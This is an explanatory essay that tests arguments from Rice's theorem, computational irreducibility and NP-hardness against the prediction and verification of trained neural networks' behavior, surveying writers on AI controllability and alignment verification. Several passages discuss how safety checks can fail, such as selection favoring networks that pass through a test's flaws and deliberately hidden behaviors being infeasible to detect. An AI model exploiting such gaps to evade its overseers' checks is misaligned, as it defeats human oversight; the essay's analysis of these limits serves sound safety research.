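# Computational irreducibility and Rice's theorem as arguments against predicting learned behavior

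## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Some writers cite Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, two ideas from the theory of computation, as reasons why nobody can work out in advance what a neural network will do. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953, rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's text whether the program will behave in a given way. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. Together the two ideas support a pessimistic view of artificial intelligence, that even someone who knew a network's whole design and everything it would learn from could not foresee its behavior, and therefore its dangers.

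Some writers see this as a reason not to write laws that demand full explanations of AI systems, and others see it as a reason to doubt that anyone should build the most capable systems.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. Its architecture specifies what to multiply, what to add, and in which order, but leaves some of the numbers blank. The numbers that fill those blanks are the weights. For example, a tiny network with two inputs might multiply each input by its own weight, add the results, and replace a negative sum with zero. Given the inputs 3 and 4, it outputs 2 if the weights are 2 and −1, and 5 if they are −1 and 2, so the same architecture can behave differently with different weights. Large language models work on the same principle with billions of weights.

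Those billions of numbers come from training rather than being chosen by hand. Dean Ball describes the process in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay for policymakers. Developers convert the training data, such as text from the internet, into numbers. The weights start out random. The network predicts the next word in a passage, and where the prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. A training run repeats this prediction and adjustment until the weights are final.

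Let *A* be the architecture, *D* the training data and *r* the random choices made during training. A training run *T* produces weights *w* = *T*(*A*, *D*, *r*), and the trained network then turns an input *x* into an output *A*(*x*, *w*). Programmers wrote *A* and *T* but not *w*, which determines nearly everything of interest about what the system does. In this sense a trained network is a program nobody wrote, which is why Ball calls networks grown rather than designed.

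Ball points out that researchers can measure every number inside a network with perfect precision, but they mostly lack a way to work out what those numbers mean. In some very small language models, researchers found single units that each represented a single concept, such as Canada. In larger models, the same unit represents several concepts.

### The argument, step by step

The strong form of the argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from several authors. None of those discussed below asserts every step. In the argument, a semantic property of a program is one that depends only on what the program computes, not on how its code is written. A non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others lack.

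1. A trained network is a computation, which its architecture and weights fix completely.
2. A training run is also a computation, which the architecture, the data and the random choices fix completely.
3. No general procedure can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every program (Rice), and some computations have no shortcut (Wolfram).
4. Trained networks and training runs are among the cases that these limits cover.
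5. So nobody can learn what a network will do except by carrying out the training run and then running the network.
6. Whether a network is hazardous depends on what it will do.
7. So nobody can analyze a network's hazards before training it.

The first two steps are nearly definitions. Most of the dispute is over step 4, the claim that limits on programs in general apply to the particular networks people train.

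A less obvious problem with step 5 is that it needs irreducibility, and Rice's theorem can't substitute for it. If no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever do some harmful thing, then running the program can't decide it either. Someone who has watched it for a week without incident can't rule out an incident on the eighth day. An author who relies on Rice's theorem alone should therefore conclude that a network is just as opaque after training as before. The claim that "we must train it to find out" instead assumes that we can find out after training.

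### Three things one might want to predict

The phrase "what a network will do" covers several questions, and the argument tends to merge them.

Someone may want to know what a given trained network outputs. The weights already exist, so one run gives the answer for any single input. The difficulty is with inputs that nobody has tried and with claims about all inputs at once. Someone else may want to know which network a training run will produce. There are no weights to inspect yet, and the computation that would need a shortcut is the training run itself. A regulator will more often want a yes-or-no answer about whether the result falls in a hazard class, meaning a set of harmful behaviors with a common feature, such as exceeding a physical limit or supplying a certain kind of knowledge.

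Perfect answers to the first two questions, for every input, would settle the question about hazards, but that question can also be settled without them. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) observes that the developers of the chess machine Deep Blue did not know which move it would make on a given turn. They could predict only that it would try to win, and it won. Yampolskiy offers this as evidence of unpredictability, and it is. But the developers also predicted the result correctly without being able to predict the moves, and they could have predicted that every move would be legal.

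Some defenders of the argument accept the distinction. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum define the "prediction problem" as telling whether the outcomes of running an AI system fall within a target set, such as all outcomes in which humanity survives or, more narrowly, those in which the system does not lie to its operators. They agree that safety does not require predicting every output, which would defeat the purpose of building the system. But they are pessimistic about predicting even whether outcomes fall within the target set, so the chess example does not answer them.

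### From explainability to control

Ball makes the mildest use of these ideas. He is responding to the US Senate's Roadmap for AI Policy, which encourages committees to consider transparency and explainability requirements for high-risk uses of AI. He places neural networks with markets and biological evolution among "emergent orders", organized systems that develop with no central organizer, which he describes as computationally irreducible. He also takes up Wolfram's suggestion that a network constrained to be understandable would be less powerful. He concludes that rules based on an expectation of perfect explainability will age badly. He expects diligent engineering to make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", but doubts they can ever be perfectly predictable.

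That falls far short of step 7. Ball's essay is also unclear about what is irreducible. He describes an emergent order that adapts to new circumstances. This fits a training run well but a finished network poorly, since the network's weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. If the training run is the irreducible part, the difficulty is in predicting which network it will produce, and that difficulty may ease considerably once the network exists.

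In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility together as established limits on prediction. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take toward its objectives, even when we know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction for systems smarter than any human. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

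This proof uses neither theorem, and its middle step is doubtful. Someone who replays a chess program's calculation on a second computer can name its next move without being any good at chess, although the second computer has to repeat all the work of the first, as irreducibility would lead one to expect. So the proof may hold for people who must predict unaided, but it gives little reason to think that people with machines can't predict. It also concerns only exact actions. Yampolskiy allows that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and he reviews others' suggestions about what can be predicted even about superintelligence, including the physicist Michael Nielsen's proposal to use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. He concludes that completely safe AI is impossible but that "Safer AI" is a reasonable aim.

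To get from there to a conclusion about danger, Yampolskiy relies on a premise about stakes. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he maintains that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution, and that where human survival is at issue "there is no such thing as partial safety". If one accepts the premise that safety cannot be partial, any gap in prediction counts as a failure of safety, and the difference between exact prediction and a bound on hazards stops mattering. Anyone who thinks a smaller risk is better than a larger one will not accept it. The paper's scope is also narrower than its title suggests, because Yampolskiy deliberately analyzes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average and easy cases to later work. He remarks that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is easy to verify and fully controllable. The journal version,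 *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the claim that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled".

### Alignment that nobody can verify

Other writers ask whether anyone could verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. The philosopher Forrest Landry gives the boldest version of this argument in a March 2023 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. He explains Rice's theorem using the example of a message from an alien civilization. The message might work like a computer virus, so we would like to know whether it is safe before we read it. But a safety test would be one algorithm used to evaluate another, and no such test works for every possible message. Landry treats an AI system as such a message and concludes that predicting its behavior is impossible even in principle.

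He then says that a safety method would have to know the system's inputs, model its internals, predict its outputs, compare those outputs with a standard, and constrain the behavior that fails the comparison. He holds that each of these steps faces an insurmountable barrier, some mathematical and some physical. He concludes that general AI is impossible to certify and, more strongly, that it is guaranteed to be misaligned with human interests.

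Rice's theorem does not support the last claim, that misalignment is guaranteed. Because there is no universal test, any test will fail on some programs, by giving a wrong answer or none. This doesn't establish how many programs are harmful, or whether a particular one is. Landry says he has other grounds for the claim, and it would have to rest entirely on them.

His reasoning has spread through online forums. *The Control Problem*, a post on LessWrong, credits all of its technical argument to him. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Rice's theorem with Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Conant–Ashby theorem (that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls). It concludes that no universal algorithm can guarantee a general-purpose system's future safety. This is a fair use of Rice's theorem as long as the conclusion is limited to universal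 algorithms.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernandez Anta and colleagues, 2016), which describes a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms humans if that computation ever finishes. Predicting the harm would require an algorithm that can decide, for every possible computation, whether it finishes, and no such algorithm exists. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the same construction would show that no general method can tell whether a program will behave as a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. They think the argument still shifts the burden of proof, so that a developer who claims a highly capable system is safe should have to show that its behavior does not depend on running arbitrary computations.

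They add their own argument, which resembles irreducibility applied to thinking. They say that no intelligent system can know for certain the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the system will act harmfully, the system could run that algorithm on itself and know the result early. They conclude that no such algorithm exists. They admit that they have no argument from first principles for the opening premise, and that the conclusion does not rule out probabilistic forecasts. For example, a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without giving it much thought. But they argue that a forecast would need a provable margin of error when the stakes are this high, and that no reliable method provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

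When Kuhn restated the argument in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a commenter answered that most people in the field had given up on guarantees long ago. Kuhn replied that he was not claiming advanced AI must be destructive, only that its safety may be harder to establish than talk of "alignment" suggests. He and Landry disagree strongly on this, though both start from computability.

### Hardness results and the missing developer

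The most recent source, Gerrit Großmann's position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), is more academic and makes computational limits one part of a broader case. Großmann points out that questions about sufficiently expressive programs can be undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case. He adds hardness results for actual neural networks. Verifying even simple properties of networks built from units like the miniature one above is NP-complete, which means that no known method handles every case in time polynomial in the network's size. To apply these limits to alignment, he relies on Ayushi Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026). It argues that deciding a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures, which can carry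 out any computation given unlimited time and memory.

Großmann states that these are worst-case results and that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Like Yampolskiy, he needs a further premise to connect the missing guarantee with danger. Yampolskiy appeals to high stakes, but Großmann appeals to the scale of use, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a hundred times in a hundred million. He concludes that AI safety is a matter of continuing risk control, with monitoring after deployment and institutions that can absorb failures, and that no one-time certificate will replace it. This conclusion is compatible with a great deal of useful analysis before training.

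*The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the programs that AI agents write and execute in languages such as Python. An agent with unrestricted access to a general-purpose language can produce arbitrary programs, so the theorem applies more directly to these programs than to a fixed set of weights. But being unable to check all the code an agent might write does not by itself limit how well we can predict what the underlying network has learned.

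Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who co-wrote *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, come closest of all these authors to saying "we must run it to find out". In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, they write of theoretical limits on verifying that code will always behave well "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior". Even this passage is about running a finished program and does not mention training.

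AI developers would be the natural people to make the full claim, since they train large models and then test them to see what they can do. A limited search found no document in which a developer justifies this practice by Rice's theorem or computational irreducibility rather than by experience with earlier models. This is weak evidence that no such document exists. Still, the seven-step argument is best read as the strongest case that can be assembled from these writers' materials, not as any company's stated position.

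## Does a limit on arbitrary programs apply to one trained network?

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer about every program. A developer who has just trained a network needs an answer only about that network. Step 4 of the argument counts trained networks among the cases that the limits cover, so it has to show why the lack of a general procedure would prevent an answer about one network.

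The standard objection is that people can predict what some programs will do, even though no procedure can do so for every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge makes this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. CSER published it in February 2021, after many popular accounts had presented *Superintelligence cannot be contained* as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone who reads the program can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers reason about specific programs every day, and some have proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification.

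*Superintelligence cannot be contained* partly anticipates this reply. It assumes that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, so a question about that one system would include questions about all programs. CSER answers that designers could build the system not to run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but people choose their computations for reasons, and nobody calls people unpredictable in principle.

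The limit applies to some single programs but not to others. A Python interpreter is one fixed program, yet no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether the interpreter will ever finish, because its inputs are themselves programs. A fixed AI system that runs any code it receives would have the same problem, but a network that performs a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions would not.

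CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". That may be true, but writing one whose outcome nobody knows takes very little. A short program can search for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) and delete a file if it finds one. Mathematicians do not know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program will ever delete the file. CSER concedes the general point, denying only that prediction is computationally impossible and calling the unintended consequences of complex programs "a great potential source of risk".

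### What "decidable" means for a single program

Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. A single yes-or-no question about one fixed program is always decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. This is true even when nobody knows which of the two is correct, as with the question of whether a program that searches for an odd perfect number will ever find one. Decidability in this sense therefore doesn't help the owner of a trained network find out what it will do.

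Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, considers testers that try to decide whether programs halt, and that may answer "I don't know" but never answer wrongly. The mathematician Alan Turing proved that this question, called the halting problem, is undecidable, so any tester *T*₁ must fail on some program *I*₁. A second tester, *T*₂, can have the right answer for *I*₁ written into it and otherwise copy *T*₁. It handles *I*₁ but must fail on some other program *I*₂, and the same step can be repeated without end. Every tester therefore fails on infinitely many programs, but for each program some tester gives the right answer, so no trained network is undecidable by itself.

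The same reasoning covers any finite collection of programs. A finite table of correct answers exists, and a tester could look the answers up, although Valmari notes that we may not know which table is the right one. The networks that share one architecture, with each weight stored to a fixed number of digits, form a finite collection, so Rice's theorem does not apply even to all of them together.

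This defeats the claim that a trained network is undecidable, but it has little practical value, since it also makes every open problem in mathematics "decidable". It is more useful to ask whether a proof about the network exists and how much computation it would take to find. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) point out in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that for some computations, the statement that they terminate can be neither proved nor refuted. The comparison with Pythagoras' theorem leaves this possibility out. But it can't arise for a network that accepts inputs of a fixed size and performs a fixed number of operations, because such a network has finitely many possible inputs and finishes on each one, so trying them all would produce either a proof or a counterexample. For these networks the only obstacle is the amount of computation required,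 and at realistic input sizes trying every input is infeasible.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) restates the impossibility argument without clearly separating one system from many. Its stated aim is to find the limits of verifying "a fixed system", and it concludes that no algorithm can certify the safe behavior of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. But the theorems behind this conclusion are about classes. Rice's theorem is about all programs, and the paper applies Trakhtenbrot's theorem to the class of all finite hardware configurations. A developer with one network and one kind of hardware doesn't need a verdict on either class.

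The conclusion also depends on demanding all three virtues at once. A developer could give up completeness and use a sound check, which never approves a network that lacks the property but may reject some that have it. That would be enough for safety if the check approved at least one network worth using.

### Programs that nobody wrote to be provable

Defenders of the argument have a good answer to the standard objection that engineers have proved some programs correct. Most of those programs were written with a proof in mind. The programmer decided what each part must do, chose a structure that makes it do so, and can explain why each loop ends and why each value stays in range. The proof records these reasons. Training selects weights for how well they predict and leaves no such record. Good performance on test data doesn't show that a network is correct on every possible input, because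 it covers only the inputs that someone tried. So proofs about operating systems give little reason to expect proofs about networks.

They can also deny that the developer is dealing with one particular program. Each training run produces a network that nobody has seen before, and the developer has to check it. The checking method must therefore work for any network that training might produce, and those networks begin to look like a class of programs again.

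The networks that a training process can produce form a class, but not necessarily one to which Rice's theorem applies. The theorem's proof uses programs that run an arbitrary computation and then behave differently if it ends, so a procedure that could always predict their behavior would also solve the halting problem. A network with a fixed number of operations can't run an arbitrary computation, so a training process that produces only such networks never produces the programs used in the proof. If the check gives no answer for a network, the developer can also discard it and train another.

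The point about reasons correctly describes present practice, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem applies equally to programs people write and programs produced by training. Since people have proved many things about programs they wrote, the theorem can't be what makes trained networks harder to prove things about. The extra difficulty must come from how training works and from what researchers currently know how to prove, and both could change.

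The practical limits on proving what programs do have changed before, even for termination, the question that Turing proved undecidable. *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, reported in May 2011 that "in contrast to popular belief, proving termination is not always impossible". For decades researchers had relied on one method of proving that programs terminate, and nobody had applied it successfully to large programs. The newer method can scale to them because it builds the argument in separate pieces. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by the same three researchers, describes a tool that handles program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, with nested loops, pointers and side effects, and reports experiments on device drivers. This progress departed from earlier expectations. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, by someone who had spent much of a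 career mapping the boundary between solvable and unsolvable problems, recalled that unsolvability had at first seemed "an insurmountable wall".

Device drivers are an easier test than neural networks, though. Their programmers presumably meant most loops to end, and such loops usually end for a reason that a tool can find. Trained weights may contain no comparable reasons, or may contain them in a form that nobody has learned to read. The history of termination proofs shows that an undecidability theorem is a poor guide to what tools can achieve on real programs, but not that similar tools will work on large networks.

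### Building aligned systems from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree with the defenders that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They therefore recommend that designers guarantee alignment through a system's architecture instead of trying to impose it on a finished model.

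They assume a judge function *J*, which takes an input *i* and an output *o* and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model *M* is aligned if *J*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) is true for every input. Designers begin with axioms, which are a finite set of models proved to be aligned and a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment. Any system they build from these in finitely many steps is also aligned, so infinitely many systems are provably aligned. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which still rules out a procedure that decides alignment for all the programs not built this way.

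The simplest construction is a filter. The judge function *J* evaluates each output the network computes. If *J* returns "true", the system releases the output. Otherwise it releases a stock output that *J* is known to accept. Every released output is therefore acceptable according to *J*, and the proof does not depend on the network's weights. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that reports its confidence that an image shows a cat. Its training data contain only the values 0 and 1, but the network might output a number above 1. A final step that limits every output to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this, whatever the network has learned.

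The filter works only if the network finishes, since the judge can't evaluate an output that never arrives. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, and nothing guarantees it will, so deployed systems stop it after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state.

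They also suggest giving the system a utility function that subtracts a growing cost for time:

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*)

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, and *C*(*t*) is a cost that eventually exceeds every possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system really maximizes *U*. Training may produce a system that pursues something else, which is the problem the paper was meant to avoid. A counter is more dependable because it stops the system regardless of what the system has learned.

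They also state that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable. That is true for inputs of a fixed length, which they assume for neural networks, but not when inputs can be any length. For example, a program could take an input of length *n*, run some other computation for *n* steps, and produce a forbidden output if that computation has finished. This program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever produces the forbidden output requires deciding whether the other computation ever halts.

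The construction leaves the judge function undefined, and Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. For the cat classifier, *J* only has to check that a number lies between 0 and 1. For a rule against helping someone make a weapon, *J* would have to recognize dangerous help in any text. Developers can train a second network to do this, and Melo and colleagues compare their filter to existing classifiers that block harmful outputs, but they acknowledge that such learned filters lack provable guarantees. If *J* is itself a trained network, the original question applies to *J* too.

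They also do not supply a list of proven parts for building a language model, which they leave to future work. Their definition of alignment does not require usefulness, since a system that always releases the stock output satisfies it perfectly. Still, the filter shows that undecidability does not rule out provable AI systems. It limits what the system releases but does not predict what the network inside would have produced.

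### How common are the hard cases?

An undecidability theorem guarantees that hard cases exist, but it doesn't establish how often they arise. A system capable of undecidable behavior may not show it in ordinary use. Python can express undecidable problems, yet programmers write Python scripts whose behavior they can predict. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* overlooks this when it uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behavior, and concludes that powerful enough models will be unpredictable.

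*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves that hard cases of the halting problem are rare for one kind of Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving one cell at a time. A table of rules gives its next move based on the current symbol and the machine's internal state. In the paper's model, the tape has a left end, where the machine starts, and extends forever to the right. A fast algorithm can decide whether a machine halts for almost all machines of this kind, meaning that the proportion it handles approaches 100 percent as the number of states grows.

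The algorithm runs the machine for as many steps as the machine has states. This works because a machine with randomly chosen rules moves like a random walk until it repeats a state, since each new state is equally likely to send it left or right. A random walk that starts at the left end of the tape will eventually step off that end, which stops the computation, and a large machine nearly always does so before it repeats a state. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) uses the general term "almost decidable" for a set whose undecidability is confined to a negligible fraction of cases.

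This is not very reassuring, because almost all of these machines are easy to predict only because they fall off the tape before doing anything interesting. Valmari describes such results as "an anomaly stealing the result". Hamkins and Miasnikov themselves find it unsatisfactory that their proof depends on the model, since it fails for tapes that are infinite in both directions. That case was still open when Bienvenu and colleagues wrote in 2015. They explain that the choice of programming language doesn't affect whether halting is decidable but greatly affects how many programs are hard. For example, it is easy to invent a language in which most programs stop at once for a trivial reason.

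Valmari considered a more realistic setting, C++ programs together with their inputs, leaving out comments and assuming unlimited memory. He proved that for any tester that never answers wrongly, the proportion of hard cases stays above some positive constant as the programs and inputs grow. However, the constant can be tiny. The proof builds a program that contains the tester, and if that program is *m* bytes long, the guaranteed proportion is about 256^−(*m*+1). For a program of 1,000 bytes, that is less than one case in 10^2400. The true proportion may be much larger, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

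*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a rough idea of what happens with small programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple abstract machine. He counted a program as unsafe if it ever performed one forbidden operation, and 1.6 percent did. Tests that ran each program for 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concludes that the obstacle to checking programs is "adversarial rather than typical".

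That conclusion fits Pérez-Acle's data, but his census left out programs whose behavior he could not settle, and these are the ones most likely to misbehave after a very long time. Longer programs also needed longer tests. When he ran programs for only eight steps, he missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 percent of those with 24. The census is not a sound basis for extrapolating to networks with billions of weights.

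### Why trained networks are a different population

Training searches for the rare weight settings that predict the data well, whereas random weights produce useless output. Counts over random programs therefore reveal little about trained networks. Trained networks might be easier to analyze than random ones if regularities in the data lead to regular structure in the weights, or harder if good predictions require intricate calculations that random programs almost never contain. Only studies of trained networks can show which is the case.

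Trained networks are also generally unlike the hard programs in undecidability proofs. Melo and colleagues describe one such program, a model that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on its own code, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Ordinary training doesn't give a network a copy of the checker or reward it for proving the checker wrong, so there is no reason to expect training to produce such a program by accident.

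Selection can nevertheless work against a checker without anyone intending it. If developers train many networks and keep only those that pass a test, or use the test's results as a training signal, they will favor networks that pass, including any that pass because of a flaw in the test. Inputs can also be adversarial when the weights are not, because a user who wants a harmful output will look for the unusual inputs that produce one. Good behavior on typical inputs offers little protection against such a user. If someone deliberately hides a behavior in a network, detecting it can be computationally infeasible.

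## Does it matter that real networks are finite?

Rice's theorem is about the set of all programs, including those that never stop, but a typical neural network always stops. In a feedforward network, numbers pass through a fixed series of layers and never return to an earlier one, so no loop can keep the network running.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is similar. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, up to a maximum number called the context length. One pass through the layers gives a probability for each possible next token, and the number of operations in that pass depends only on the length of the text. To produce more than one token, a surrounding program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass.

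That surrounding program is a loop, and it could run forever. But suppose the model takes only the last *n* tokens as input, always picks the most probable next one, and computes with a fixed number of digits. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, there are at most *V*ⁿ different full windows. Among *V*ⁿ + 1 full windows, at least two must be the same, and the output repeats from then on. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the model will ever stop, or ever output a given word, by running it until it stops or repeats, so Rice's theorem does not cover models of this kind.

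This argument is less reassuring than it looks, because it applies to every physical computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, so it too must eventually stop or repeat a state. Programmers still treat questions about Python programs as undecidable, because nobody could wait for the repeat. It is more useful to know that one pass through a network is short. A standard language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token, which a modern chip can do in a fraction of a second. The bound of *V*ⁿ steps on the outer loop, like the laptop's bound, is too large to be useful.

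### Networks that are Turing-complete on paper

Several theorems seem to contradict all this, since they prove that neural networks are Turing-complete. Each of them removes one of the limits.

In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network, which feeds its own results back in at the next step, can simulate any Turing machine using a fixed number of units. Their network stores the machine's tape in the digits of two numbers, one for each side of the reading head. A 0 on the tape becomes the base-four digit 1 and a 1 becomes the digit 3, so the symbols 1, 0 are stored as 0.31. To add a symbol, the network divides the number by four and puts a new digit in front. To remove one, it multiplies by four and subtracts the leading digit.

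Each stored symbol takes one base-four digit, or two bits, and a Turing machine may need to store any number of symbols. The proof therefore requires numbers of unlimited precision. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant bits, so it could hold about a dozen symbols before rounding lost the rest.

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved a similar result for transformers in *Attention is Turing-Complete* (2021). Their transformer also computes with unlimited precision, and it writes as many intermediate outputs as the simulated machine has steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later assumed a more realistic precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. At that precision, a single pass can solve only problems that suit very shallow parallel circuits. Their paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows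 that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens before answering can simulate about one Turing machine step per token. If the number of tokens may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, such transformers solve exactly the tractable problems. They become Turing-complete only when both the number of tokens and the context have no limit.

External memory comes closest to how people use these models. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans connected a large language model, Flan-U-PaLM, to a memory that it could read and write. Without changing the weights, he designed prompts that made the combination simulate a universal Turing machine. Each call to the model had a bounded input and finished, and all the unlimited storage was outside the model. An AI agent that can save files and run code is in the same position, except that its disk is finite. Undecidability is therefore as relevant to an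 agent as to any other computer program, although the network inside the agent remains a short, fixed calculation.

These theorems show what some choice of weights or prompts can do. Siegelmann and Sontag worked out their weights by hand, and Schuurmans did the same with his prompts. The theorems are not evidence that training tends to produce networks that simulate arbitrary machines.

### Decidable does not mean feasible

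A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10^4,699, different texts of 1,000 tokens. If there were one computer for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and each computer tested 10²⁰ texts a second for 10¹⁸ seconds (more than twice the age of the universe), together they would cover 10¹¹⁸ texts, or about one in every 10^4,581. A text of 1,000 tokens is only a page or two, far less than current models accept.

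Exhaustive search is therefore useless here, but other methods may still work. For example, the miniature network from the first section has weights of 2 and −1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is largest when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, so a single calculation shows that the output can't exceed 2 for any such pair of inputs.

The number of cases alone does not determine how hard a proof is to find. Gumbau Mezquita offers chess as an example of a problem that is decidable but hopeless. A correct move exists in each of its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, but no monitor could examine them all. Chess remains unsolved, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw, and they did so without examining most of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions.

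### The cost of a checker that is always right

The time-hierarchy theorem shows that some problems take more time to solve than others, no matter how clever the algorithm is. The same reasoning shows that checking programs takes a minimum amount of time, even when every program stops.

Suppose a checker *C* takes a program *p*, an input *x* and a number *T*. It always answers correctly whether *p*, given *x*, performs some forbidden action within its first *T* steps. Anyone could get the answer by running *p* for *T* steps. To see whether *C* could always be much faster, build a program *D* that works as follows:

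1. *D* receives the text of a program *p*.
2. *D* runs *C* to find out whether *p*, given its own text as input, performs the forbidden action within *T* steps.
3. If *C* answers yes, *D* stops without performing the action. If *C* answers no, *D* performs it immediately.

Now give *D* its own text. If *C* answered in far fewer than *T* steps, *D* would have time to do the opposite of what *C* predicted, and *C* would be wrong. Since *C* is never wrong, it must spend nearly *T* steps on this question, so that *D* runs out of time. For a *T* of one billion, *C* needs nearly a billion steps. (*T* must be much larger than the length of *D*, which needs a few steps to set up the question.)

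A time limit thus removes undecidability, but for some programs no always-correct checker can do much better than running them. The proof constructs only programs that contain the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts, which training is unlikely to produce by accident. It also concerns one input at a time. For a feedforward network, *T* is the length of a single pass, so the minimum computation is no more than running the network already takes. The result matters more for an agent that works for days, where *T* is large. Computational irreducibility concerns whether a particular process of that kind has a shortcut.

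### Why checking every input is NP-complete

A safety guarantee requires showing that no input in some region produces a forbidden output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative sums with zero, as the miniature network's do. One run of the network is enough to confirm a violation, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is in the worst case as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

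The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", and the task is to determine whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Every known method takes exponential time on the hardest puzzles. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes *b* − *a* − *c* and replaces negative results with zero outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such unit for each clause, and their outputs add up to zero exactly when every clause holds. Two more units for each variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out answers such as "half true". A method that always determined quickly whether such a network can output zero would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

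*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks built this way. A puzzle with *v* variables and *c* clauses becomes a network with *v* inputs, *c* + 2*v* hidden units and two outputs. The puzzles have known answers, so the organizers can use them to catch mistakes in verification tools.

The question is hard because each unit can either pass its sum on or output zero. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and standard methods answer the question quickly. Only units that can change mode within the region increase the number of combinations. If there are *k* such units, there may be up to 2ᵏ combinations to consider.

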